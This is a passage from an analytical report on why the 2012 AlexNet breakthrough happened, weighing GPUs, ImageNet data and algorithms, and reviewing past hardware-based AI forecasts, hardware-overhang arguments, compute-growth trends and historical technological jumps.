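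Hindsight is a more serious problem. Journalists interview researchers whose ideas worked, and seldom those who were just as confident in ideas that failed. Memories also change once people know how things turned out. Hinton told the New Yorker that after his group's speech results in 2009 he advised a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one and was turned down. This suggests that he saw the value of GPUs three years before AlexNet, but he told the story more than a decade later.

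Statements made before the outcome was known are better evidence than those made afterwards. In their 2012 paper, the AlexNet team predicted that their results would improve if they simply waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets. But the winning error rate in the ImageNet competition kept falling over the next three years without a bigger training set, and faster GPUs alone were not enough, because very deep networks also needed shortcut connections. The team seems to have underestimated how much new network designs would matter.

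### What researchers said when asked

Surveys reach people with less of a personal stake. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) put five "what if" questions to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Each participant received three of the five at random and, for each, estimated how much less progress in AI there would have been if one thing about the past decade had been different.

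| Imagined change | Answers | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 71 | 30% |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 64 | 50% |
| Half as much effort on larger and more available training datasets | 71 | 40% |
| Half as much funding | 68 | 40% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 59 | 50% |

The sample is small. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives 352 respondents for the whole 2016 survey, but the 333 answers in the table imply that only about 111 of them saw these questions. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so the difference between 40% and 50% may mean little.

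The questions describe cuts of different sizes. If costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold, a dollar buys a quarter as much computing, whereas the questions about researchers, data and funding halve the input. AI Impacts chose the factor of five because it is about half the fall on a logarithmic scale. The question about algorithms is the closest match to the hardware question, since it also halves a rate of progress, and the two have the same median. The survey therefore gives no reason to rank hardware above algorithms, and only weak evidence for ranking it above data, since the hardware cut was larger. The hardware question also included 75% as a sample answer, which may have raised responses, while the questions about data, funding and algorithms mentioned only 20%.

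The medians can't be read as shares of the credit. If progress were the sum of a hardware part and an algorithm part, halving both would halve the total, so the losses from halving each part alone should add up to about 50%. But the medians add up to 100%. Respondents may have thought that each input is worth much less without the other, as the residual-network experiments suggest. Or they may have answered each question without thinking about the others.

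A 20-fold fall in ten years means costs halved about every 28 months. This rate reflects the steady trend in chips and excludes the one-off gain of 10 to 20 times that a laboratory got by moving from well-programmed CPUs to GPUs. The survey also covered all of AI, and respondents could interpret "progress" as they liked. Its results are informed opinion about AI in general over the decade to 2016 and provide little direct evidence about image recognition.

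AI Impacts asked the same questions in 2022 and 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 results, from 2,778 respondents across six publication venues, with a response rate of 15%. Respondents again thought that a slower fall in hardware costs would have reduced progress the most. This time they ranked algorithms with researcher effort as the inputs that mattered least, although they thought all five had contributed substantially. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues say that the fairly even answers count against the "common narrative" that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress. The journal version, published under the same title (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), omits that remark. The omission seems wise because the hardware question still involved a larger cut than most of the others.

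According to both versions, suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. The 2023 survey is also a poor guide to the AlexNet period because it covered the decade after the win. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years, and so knew about the events of 2012 only second-hand.

### The Bitter Lesson and a reply

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues from a longer record. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he writes that over 70 years of AI research, "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His argument has roughly these steps:

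1. The cost of computing falls exponentially, so within a little more than the length of a typical research project, far more of it becomes available.
2. Researchers who build their own knowledge of a problem into a program get better results at first, but their methods stop improving and can hold the field back.
3. Search and learning are general methods that keep improving as they get more computing.
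4. General methods therefore win in the long run.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He says vision researchers once looked for edges or SIFT features, but have since replaced all these methods with networks that use little more than convolution and a few kinds of invariance.

The contest results fit the second step well, since hand-designed systems had stopped improving by 2012. They fit the third less well, because plain networks stopped benefiting from extra layers past a certain depth. Sutton also says little about where the training data comes from. ImageNet's labels record what thousands of people knew about photographs, so the system still relied on human knowledge, now supplied through the data instead of the program.

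The essay's evidence is also weak because Sutton chose his cases after seeing which methods had won, and did not count the times when a general method got more computing and still failed. His claim that general methods win "ultimately" sets no date, so it would have fitted just as well if AlexNet had arrived in 2005 or 2025. The argument therefore cannot be used to estimate how much GPUs sped up progress.

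The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He mainly objected that neural networks still relied on human ingenuity. People designed convolutional networks to recognize an object anywhere in the picture, and making a network learn to do this from scratch would require vastly more computation. He added that people still had to design each network's layout, that the networks needed far more examples than a child does, and that Moore's law was slowing. He wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including human effort and electricity.

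Brooks's argument fits AlexNet's period better than Sutton's. LeNet-5 reused the same filters across the image, so its first layer needed only a small fraction of the weights it would otherwise have required. AlexNet's makers also knew that mirroring a photograph doesn't change what kind of object it shows, so they used mirrored copies to enlarge their training set. Later results support Sutton. Transformers have no built-in convolution, and from 2020 they matched the best convolutional networks on photographs, but only after training on hundreds of millions of images. With ImageNet alone they did slightly worse. How much knowledge researchers need to build in seems to depend on how much data and computing they have, and in 2012 they had too little of both to do without convolution.

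### The Hardware Lottery

Sara Hooker, then at Google, also gives computing a central role but draws a different lesson. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), she argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker argues that because designing a new chip takes years and a great deal of money, companies build chips for large existing markets, and researchers have to use what is available. In her account, ideas that suit those chips produce good results quickly and attract more people, while other ideas look like failures even if they are sound. Her main example is neural networks. The main algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but a suitable chip became available only two decades later, and only because of demand for better video games.

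Sutton thinks cheaper computing helps general methods sooner or later, whatever the details. Hooker thinks the kind of chip matters, and that a sound idea may go unused for decades or forever. Her claim is harder to test, because an idea that nobody could run produces few results.

Paul Barham and Michael Isard, also at Google, described a possible case in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). Hinton and his colleagues had proposed capsule networks, in which a group of neurons represents a part of an object and passes on a small matrix describing the part's position and orientation. An ordinary convolution multiplies one number by one weight at each step, while a convolution between capsules multiplies two four-by-four matrices, which takes 64 multiplications.

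That is still simple, regular arithmetic, which a GPU should do well. But the frameworks relied on routines that engineers had tuned by hand for the standard operations, and none of them suited this calculation. To use those routines, a programmer had to copy and rearrange the data many times, which wasted most of the chip's speed. Barham and Isard argued that engineers kept making well-known networks faster, which made unusual ones less attractive by comparison. Libraries such as cuDNN, which sped up convolution after 2014, may have had this side effect.

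The case of capsule networks shows that existing tools can slow an idea down, but not that capsule networks would otherwise have beaten convolutional ones. Their inventor was also famous and had Google's resources behind him. The 2011 ImageNet contest is further evidence against the view that hardware luck alone decided which methods succeeded, because one of its winners also had GPUs and still made no leap with hand-designed features. Convolutional networks suited the hardware better, but they also seem to have been the better idea.

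### Speech recognition without ImageNet

If deep learning's success depended on a huge new labelled dataset, neural networks should not have taken over in fields without an equivalent of ImageNet. Speech recognition is the obvious field to check.

Speech recognisers of the 2000s cut a recording into overlapping slices, a hundred a second, and estimated which speech sound each slice belonged to, usually by describing each sound with a mixture of bell curves. A second model then found the most likely sequence of sounds and words. Researchers had tried using neural networks to estimate the sounds since around 1990, but mixtures of bell curves remained the standard method.

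In 2009 Hinton's group trained a deeper network on TIMIT, a set of recorded sentences from the late 1980s. It misidentified 23.0% of speech sounds, fewer than the other methods they compared. Within three years, groups at Microsoft, Google and IBM had tried deep networks on larger tasks. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012), which Hinton wrote with researchers from all three companies, compares the two methods on the same training data:

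| Task | Hours of training speech | Error, bell curves | Error, deep network | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The telephone recordings dated from the early 1990s, so new data cannot explain the largest gain. When engineers trained the older method on about 2,000 hours of speech instead of 309, its error fell to 18.6%, almost the same as the network's. On this task, changing the method reduced error about as much as using more than six times as much data.

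GPUs were probably an important part of the change. Microsoft trained its network for telephone speech on a server with GPUs, and Hinton's group used CUDA for the 2009 experiment. The method had also improved. The new networks had more layers, chose among thousands of finely divided speech sounds, and were often trained first on unlabelled recordings. So the speech comparison holds the data fixed, but it can't separate the effect of GPUs from the effect of better algorithms.

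Speech also differs from vision in a way that supports Li. A field needed a large enough labelled dataset, and speech happened to have one already. When GPUs became easy to program, speech researchers had hundreds of hours of transcribed recordings, while most vision datasets were still small. AlexNet made about 37% fewer errors than the runner-up, a slightly larger reduction than the best result in the table, but only after someone had collected the photographs.

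### Without gaming chips

Understanding AI says that AlexNet would not have been possible without CUDA, and that training was hundreds of times faster on two GPUs than on a CPU. The timing tests suggest a smaller speedup for two GPUs, between 26 and 120 times, depending on the quality of the CPU code.

If games had never created a market for powerful graphics chips and CPUs had kept doubling in speed every 21 months, a single CPU would have taken about eight years to close a 26-fold gap, so AlexNet would have arrived around 2020. A team willing to wait a month for each training run instead of six days could have built it about four years earlier. These dates are rough and assume nobody used more than one CPU.

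Large companies already used thousands of CPU cores. In 2012, a few months before AlexNet's win, a Google cluster of 16,000 cores trained a network to sort ImageNet pictures into about 20,000 categories, a much harder test than the one AlexNet won. The network was right only 15.8% of the time, but that was 70% better than the previous best. *Project Adam* (2014), by Chilimbi and colleagues at Microsoft, described a cluster of 120 ordinary servers, without GPUs, that roughly doubled Google's accuracy.

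Networks could therefore learn from ImageNet on CPUs by 2014 at the latest. Without GPUs, this would probably have happened later, because Microsoft's engineers had seen AlexNet succeed and knew what kind of network to build. But Google had started its project before AlexNet existed, so at least one rich company would have kept trying. A delay of two to five years seems a reasonable guess.

An earlier leap looks much less likely. Understanding AI points out that even a supercomputer would not have been enough for LeCun in the early 1990s, because collecting the images would have been hugely expensive before Google's image search and Mechanical Turk. By 2009, however, researchers had both CUDA and ImageNet. Training AlexNet on two GTX 280 cards from 2008 would have taken about three weeks, if the network had fitted into their memory. The delay until 2012 may have been due less to equipment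 than to how few people still believed in neural networks.

Gaming chips probably mattered more to what happened after the win than to the win itself. Rivals caught up within a year, and a university group could do this research for the price of a few graphics cards. If the first convincing result had come from a cluster of a hundred or more servers, most academic laboratories could not have checked it, let alone improved on it. Progress with hand-designed features had already stalled, so neural networks would probably still have replaced them. But with fewer people working on neural networks, the gains of 2013 to 2015 might have taken much longer.

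## Hardware-based forecasts made before the jump

Before 2012, a few writers used the falling price of computing to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. Others replied that software was the real limit. Neither group predicted AlexNet. The price of computing was a fair guide to the decade in which image recognition would improve sharply, but a poor guide to the year, the method or the size of the jump.

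### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave one of the most detailed calculations. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs already did similar work. He measured computing in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

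1. The retina detects edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS.

The last step assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful work for its size as the retina does. Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so its speed was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower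 to chess. This is a weak check, since a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

Moravec then asked when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000, because he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. By his account, computing power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He expected 100 million MIPS to reach that price in the 2020s.

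### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec acknowledged that many experienced AI researchers scoffed at such dates because the field had achieved so little in half a century. He replied that their computers had barely improved. Computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because funding shrank and the number of research groups grew. Laboratories went from machines costing millions of dollars to $10,000 workstations of about the same speed.

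He used chess as a comparison. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for publicity, and the programs improved steadily from beginner level in the 1950s to world champion in 1997. But chess benefits unusually from fast hardware, because a program that examines more positions usually plays better.

The 1989 digit reader fits Moravec's account of the freeze. LeCun's group trained it on a Sun workstation at about 260,000 FLOP/s, and Moravec rated a typical Sun workstation of the mid-1980s at about 1 MIPS.

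Moravec also listed what vision programs could do at each speed. At 1 MIPS they could follow a white line, and at 100 MIPS a road. Finding three-dimensional objects in clutter would take 10,000 MIPS. He noticed that learning became more useful as machines got faster. Programs that read printed text at 10 MIPS relied on hand-built feature detectors, while those running at more than 100 MIPS learned unusual typefaces from examples. Image recognition made a similar shift from hand-built to learned features 14 years later.

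### Synapses, supercomputers and accelerating returns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used two estimates of the brain's computing power. For the lower one, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's figure, which is 10¹⁴ operations a second. For the upper one he counted signals between neurons:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits ≈ 10¹⁷ operations a second

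The product is actually 2.5 × 10¹⁷, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom calculated when such machines would reach each level if speeds doubled every 12 or 18 months:

| Estimate | Operations a second | Best supercomputers reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, scaled up | 10¹⁴ | 2004 to 2008 |
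| Signals between neurons | 10¹⁷ | 2015 to 2024 |

AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines of the same power. The lower forecast was accurate. In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. He added that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and he repeated this in 2008.

For software, Bostrom expected researchers to copy the brain's basic principles, and made "a wild guess" that neuroscience would know enough by 2012. AlexNet appeared that year, but it did not come from neuroscience. Its makers used backpropagation to train a network of 650,000 neurons, although Bostrom had said the method worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". He also doubted that anyone could supply the detailed corrections backpropagation needs, except in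 "certain well-defined specialized tasks", and AlexNet's task, labelling photographs, was of that kind.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known of these forecasters, claimed more broadly in books published in 1999 and 2005 that the rate of exponential growth itself grows, which he called the law of accelerating returns. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his estimate that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate. Scott Aaronson's review of the 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Far*, gives Kurzweil's date for the most dramatic changes as about 2045. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* says that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable".

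### The case that software was the limit

Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, two leading AI researchers, had already taken the opposing view in 1984, that real advances would need breakthroughs in programming. They told Fortune magazine that the expert systems then in fashion used 20-year-old programming techniques, which cheaper computers had made practical.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil in October 2011, a year before AlexNet's win. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that getting the software requires understanding the brain in detail, copying one, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these likely by 2045. They expected a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about a natural system,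 the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step.

AI Impacts objects that Allen and Greaves offer too little evidence to judge whether progress was too slow. Even slow progress could reach a goal by 2045 if the goal is close enough, and Allen and Greaves measured neither the rate of progress nor how much remained to be done. In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen did not seem to have read his 2005 book. He said that critics had told him after his 1999 book that hardware was improving rapidly while software was not improving.

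In a 2010 report quoted in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, the US president's science advisers wrote that gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. But *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) points out that the advisers relied on a single example, programs for solving linear optimisation problems.

### Grace's six fields

Katja Grace collected more data in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied the risks of advanced AI. The report came out in August 2013, after AlexNet, but most of its data are older. To estimate how much algorithms had contributed, Grace took the overall improvement in a field and subtracted a rough estimate of what faster hardware had contributed. She found that the gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware,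 which would make algorithms responsible for a third to a half of the total.

| Field | Improvement | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 rating points a year | About half |
| Go | About one stone of handicap a year | About half |
| Physics simulations | Varied | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | About 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
| Mixed integer programming (a kind of optimisation) | Speed doubled each year on the same hardware | None |

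Grace warned that people tend to report on the algorithms that improve fastest, so her figures may overstate software's contribution. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), a later study that also covers chess and Go, attributes 49% to 94% of the improvement in five fields to computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that algorithms account for nearly two-thirds of the improvement in image recognition between AlexNet and a 2015 residual network, more than Grace's range would suggest.

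She did not divide the credit for progress in machine learning, where she found "steeply diminishing progress" in accuracy and noted only that progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had written in 2012 that software for vision and language usually levelled off well below human ability. The speech researcher Roger Moore thought that error rates in transcribing conversation were approaching a floor of 20% to 50%. By then, a deep network had already cut the error rate on one set of telephone conversations to 18.5%. Both men were right about the record of the older methods, but that record was a poor guide to what a different method could do.

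### Moravec's numbers and AlexNet

Moravec wrote that programs took about an hour to find objects in clutter at 10 MIPS, which comes to 36 billion instructions. One pass of an image through AlexNet takes 1.45 billion FLOP. The team's 16.4% contest result averaged five networks over ten crops of each image, so it took about 72 billion FLOP per image. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, Moravec's figure was within about a factor of two of AlexNet's. This is partly luck, because his programs located objects in three dimensions, while AlexNet chose among 1,000 names.

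The two GPUs that trained AlexNet averaged about 10¹² FLOP/s, equivalent to about a million MIPS. Moravec put the computing power available to a single AI program in 1998 at 500 MIPS. The table projects that figure forward using each of the three doubling times he mentioned.

| Target | MIPS | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in clutter | 10,000 | 2002 | 2004 | 2007 |
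| Training AlexNet in under a week | 1 million | 2009 | 2014 | 2020 |
| Matching the human brain | 100 million | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |

The middle row is the best evidence for the hardware forecasts, since 2012 falls well inside its range. But that row uses AlexNet's requirements, which nobody knew in 1998. A reader relying only on Moravec's list of vision tasks would have expected machines to find objects in cluttered scenes five to ten years before AlexNet. Moravec foresaw that manufacturers would train programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in the finished robots, but he did not estimate how much training a vision program would need.

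His account of the trend holds up well. Going from 1 MIPS in 1990 to a million MIPS in 2012 takes 20 doublings in 22 years, close to the yearly doubling he reported for AI researchers' machines in the 1990s. About four of those doublings came from the switch to graphics chips, so a forecaster who looked only at ordinary processors would have expected slower growth.

Some supercomputers had the raw speed to train AlexNet long before 2012. At full speed throughout, the fastest one in 1997 could have done the required 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations in under four days, and Blue Gene/L could have done them in about half an hour in 2005. But a machine twice as fast as the 1997 one cost $94 million. Moravec was right that AI researchers would have to wait for cheap machines, though they also had to wait for the ImageNet dataset.

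### What the forecasts missed

Neither Moravec nor Bostrom mentioned graphics chips in these papers. Bostrom suggested connecting many moderately fast processors, and Moravec expected chips with several processors and more than 100,000 MIPS within about ten years. Neither foresaw that demand for video games would make such chips cheap. They gave dates for human-level hardware but not for image recognition.

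Of these forecasters, Moravec came closest to anticipating the role of training data. He wrote that large computers would "process large training sets under careful human supervision", and described thousands of volunteers at his university who recorded speech in return for pizza. He did not discuss who would label a million photographs or how long that might take.

The forecasts also suggested gradual change. Moravec compared computing to a flood that slowly covers a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands and physical skills on the peaks. Grace found mostly incremental improvements in the six fields she studied. But AlexNet cut the contest error by more than nine percentage points in one year. Allen and Greaves were more accurate on this point, since they expected scientific progress to be irregular, with breakthroughs at unpredictable times.

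They were less accurate about what software would require. They thought nobody could write the necessary programs without a deep scientific understanding of human thought. AlexNet does not refute this, because they were discussing human-level AI, but it did show that a program could learn to recognise a thousand kinds of object without anyone understanding how people do it.

In a 2013 email that Grace quotes, Yann LeCun credited AlexNet's success to "a ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs", a large dataset, and eight months of trying out tricks on his own "good old convolutional net". Because he wrote this soon after the event, it is better evidence than the later recollections. His account supports the hardware forecasters' view that speed mattered and their critics' view that human effort was needed. But most of that effort went into improving an old method, whereas the critics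 had expected software to require new science.

### How widely people held these views

Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder. A collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI contained only three made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. In all three, they extrapolated computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. Hardware forecasts dominate the published record for those years, but three forecasts by two people are very weak evidence of what the field believed.

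The rest of the collection is narrow too. Muehlhauser counts five forecasts by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close group of futurists from the 1990s and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. He puts the remainder at 29, but the correct number is probably 19, because 29 would bring the total to 75 instead of 65. The futurists read and promoted each other's work, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Bostrom, for example, used Moravec's retina figure and also announced Moravec's paper on a futurist mailing list in March 1998 (*ANNOUNCEMENT*).

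Contractors working with MIRI assembled the original collection, and Muehlhauser thinks people with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts. He found several more himself without searching thoroughly. Researchers who expected slow progress may also have had little reason to publish a date.

A 1972 survey, the only early one identified, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said longer. The next survey identified was from 2005. Moravec remarked that many veterans of the field expected to wait centuries, which also suggests that his view was a minority one.

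These forecasts all concern human-level AI, so they give little idea of what vision researchers expected in their own field. LeCun's email is more direct evidence. He wrote that the whole computer vision community was "stunned" to see an error of 15% when everyone else was getting 25%.

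## How forecasters have treated compute-driven jumps since

Since 2012, forecasters have linked computing power to the future of AI in two main ways. Some warn of a hardware overhang, in which better software suddenly makes use of existing computers and AI improves very quickly. Others extrapolate the growth in training compute since AlexNet to estimate when AI will reach a given level. The leap in image recognition is only modest evidence for an overhang, because the hardware behind it had been available for just a few years. The growth in training compute is real, but early estimates overstated its speed, and forecasts of its future path have been both too high and too low.

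### Idle hardware and sudden AI

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg began with the hardware-based argument of Moravec and others that computers more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within a few decades. The software would probably follow within another two decades, bringing human-level AI before 2060. Critics usually attack the second step, since having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to program it. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if the critics were right.

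Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), considers two cases. If hardware is the limit, researchers will build human-level AI as soon as the largest machine they can afford can run it. They will have little capacity left for more copies, so further progress will depend on how fast hardware improves. If software is the limit, chips will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once they find them, they can immediately run many copies, or much faster ones.

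Suppose one human-level program needs a $10 million computer, and the price of computing halves every two years. If the software is ready now, a project with $10 million can run one copy. If the software takes another 20 years, the same $10 million will be enough to run 1,024 copies as soon as it works. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect AI to arrive early and then improve gradually, while pessimists should expect it to arrive late and suddenly.

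He leaned towards the pessimists. Important ideas depend on earlier ones, so 10,000 people working for one year probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. But two years before AlexNet, he listed computer vision among the fields in which better hardware had allowed "some amazing improvements".

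The idea spread quickly among people worried about advanced AI. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than necessary. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon repeated the argument in 2012. In *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom added that copies of the first AI could soon outnumber people and might think thousands or millions of times faster.

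Bostrom made the overhang part of a general model in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, gives his equation as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the effort doubles and recalcitrance halves, intelligence grows four times as fast. Plentiful, cheap hardware lowers recalcitrance, because a project can expand by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. According to *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group, Bostrom therefore thought faster progress in chips was probably bad. It would leave people less time to respond to an intelligence explosion and give small, less careful projects a better chance of starting one.

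### Was AlexNet a hardware overhang?

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist when the software is ready. AlexNet fits part of this description. Programmable graphics cards had been on sale since 2007, millions of people owned one, and the basic algorithm was more than 20 years old. Once the Toronto team had shown what to do, other laboratories could buy the same cards, and most entrants in the 2013 contest used deep networks.

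The overhang was small, though. ImageNet's photographs became available only in 2009, so all the ingredients had existed together for about three years. A GTX 580 was 3.4 times as fast at matrix multiplication as the GTX 280 of 2008. By waiting until 2012, the team therefore gained less than two doublings in speed per card, far short of the several orders of magnitude that Tallinn had in mind.

A large overhang should also have produced a burst of progress as soon as people used more machines. Researchers in 2013 could have bought a thousand cards instead of two, but they didn't yet know how to use them well. Coates and colleagues' network with 11 billion parameters did worse than a smaller one, and plain networks stopped improving beyond a certain depth. The contest error took three years to fall from 16.4% to 3.57%, while researchers worked out new designs.

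Deep learning also differs from the AI that Shulman and Sandberg described. They assumed that the first system would need nearly all of a project's hardware to run, but a neural network needs far more arithmetic to train than to use. Training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, enough to label more than 320 million photographs with the finished network. A laboratory with just enough hardware to train a network can therefore run many copies of it afterwards, even if software was never the bottleneck.

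### Why large overhangs may be rare

One objection in the reading group's discussion was that researchers use cheap resources as soon as they help, so if more hardware makes a program better, its developers will already have bought plenty before it reaches human level. The same objection applies to Bostrom's suggestion that a new AI might leap ahead by reading the whole internet, because its developers would probably have given it most of the internet to read before it became intelligent.

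Another participant replied that a program might not be able to use any of the extra resources until someone finds the right algorithm. That is possible, but the sudden improvement would then come from the algorithm, and the idle hardware would only make the improvement larger.

The objection is stronger if hardware and software can substitute for each other. Suppose an efficient algorithm needs 10 units of computing to reach some level of skill, and a crude one needs 1,000. As computers improve, researchers can reach that level with the crude algorithm before anyone invents the efficient one, so less hardware stands idle. A large overhang builds up only if no crude version works.

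In image recognition, a few groups such as IDSIA used GPUs early, but most left them idle because they believed neural networks were a dead end. This created an overhang of a few years, which ended soon after one convincing result. A similar mistake could last longer in a field where testing an idea costs more than two gaming cards.

### The growth of training compute

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published *AI and Compute*, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. They estimated that the training compute of the largest AI experiments grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, in 2017. This meant that compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than 11-fold a year.

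That pace did not last. OpenAI estimated that training took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, the language model it announced in May 2020. Training compute had only doubled in two and a half years, when the trend implied about 500-fold growth. AlphaGo Zero used an exceptional amount of compute for its time, and a trend that ends on such a system will look too steep.

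Jaime Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 systems for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, in line with improvements in chips, and about every six months afterwards. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, also treats six months as the better figure. Epoch AI, the research group that Sevilla directs, reported in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, or doubling every five to six months.

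To see how much of this growth came from cheaper chips, it helps to write

training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

Ben Cottier and colleagues, also working with Epoch, estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, FLOP per dollar must have grown about 1.9-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for nearly 60% of the growth in compute. The split is rough because the two estimates cover different periods.

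Cheaper chips also explain only part of the remaining 40%. According to Epoch, price-performance for chips of this kind improved by only about 30% a year. Much of the difference probably came from circuits designed for neural networks and from lower-precision arithmetic, which let a chip of the same price do more operations per second.

Spending mattered even more in the first years. As noted earlier, Hernandez and Brown attribute more than 80% of the 300,000-fold growth in compute to 2018, measured on a logarithmic scale, to bigger budgets and more chips in parallel. AlexNet ran on two cards that sold for about $500 each, so companies could spend thousands of times as much before the cost troubled them. Budgets that start at hundreds of millions of dollars can't grow that much.

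### How often technology jumps

A trend line is a poor guide if progress comes in leaps, so AI Impacts looked for leaps in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, as AI Impacts did for AlexNet. The researchers asked people for likely examples, searched for others and then looked for data on each. In their example, a quantity has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later it reaches 800, so 100 years of progress have arrived in five, a jump of 95 years.

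They called a jump of at least ten years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new record departed from it.

| Result for 38 trends | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one jump of ten years or more | 20 |
| Trends with at least one jump of 100 years or more | 15 |
| Trends with at least one large, robust jump | 12 |
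| Separate events behind the large, robust jumps | 10 |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest of the ten events. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half to twice the power of TNT per unit of weight, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The other events include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic and a superconductor discovered in 1987. AlexNet's improvement amounted to less than ten years of progress at the previous rate, as did every improvement in chess programs between 1984 and 2018.

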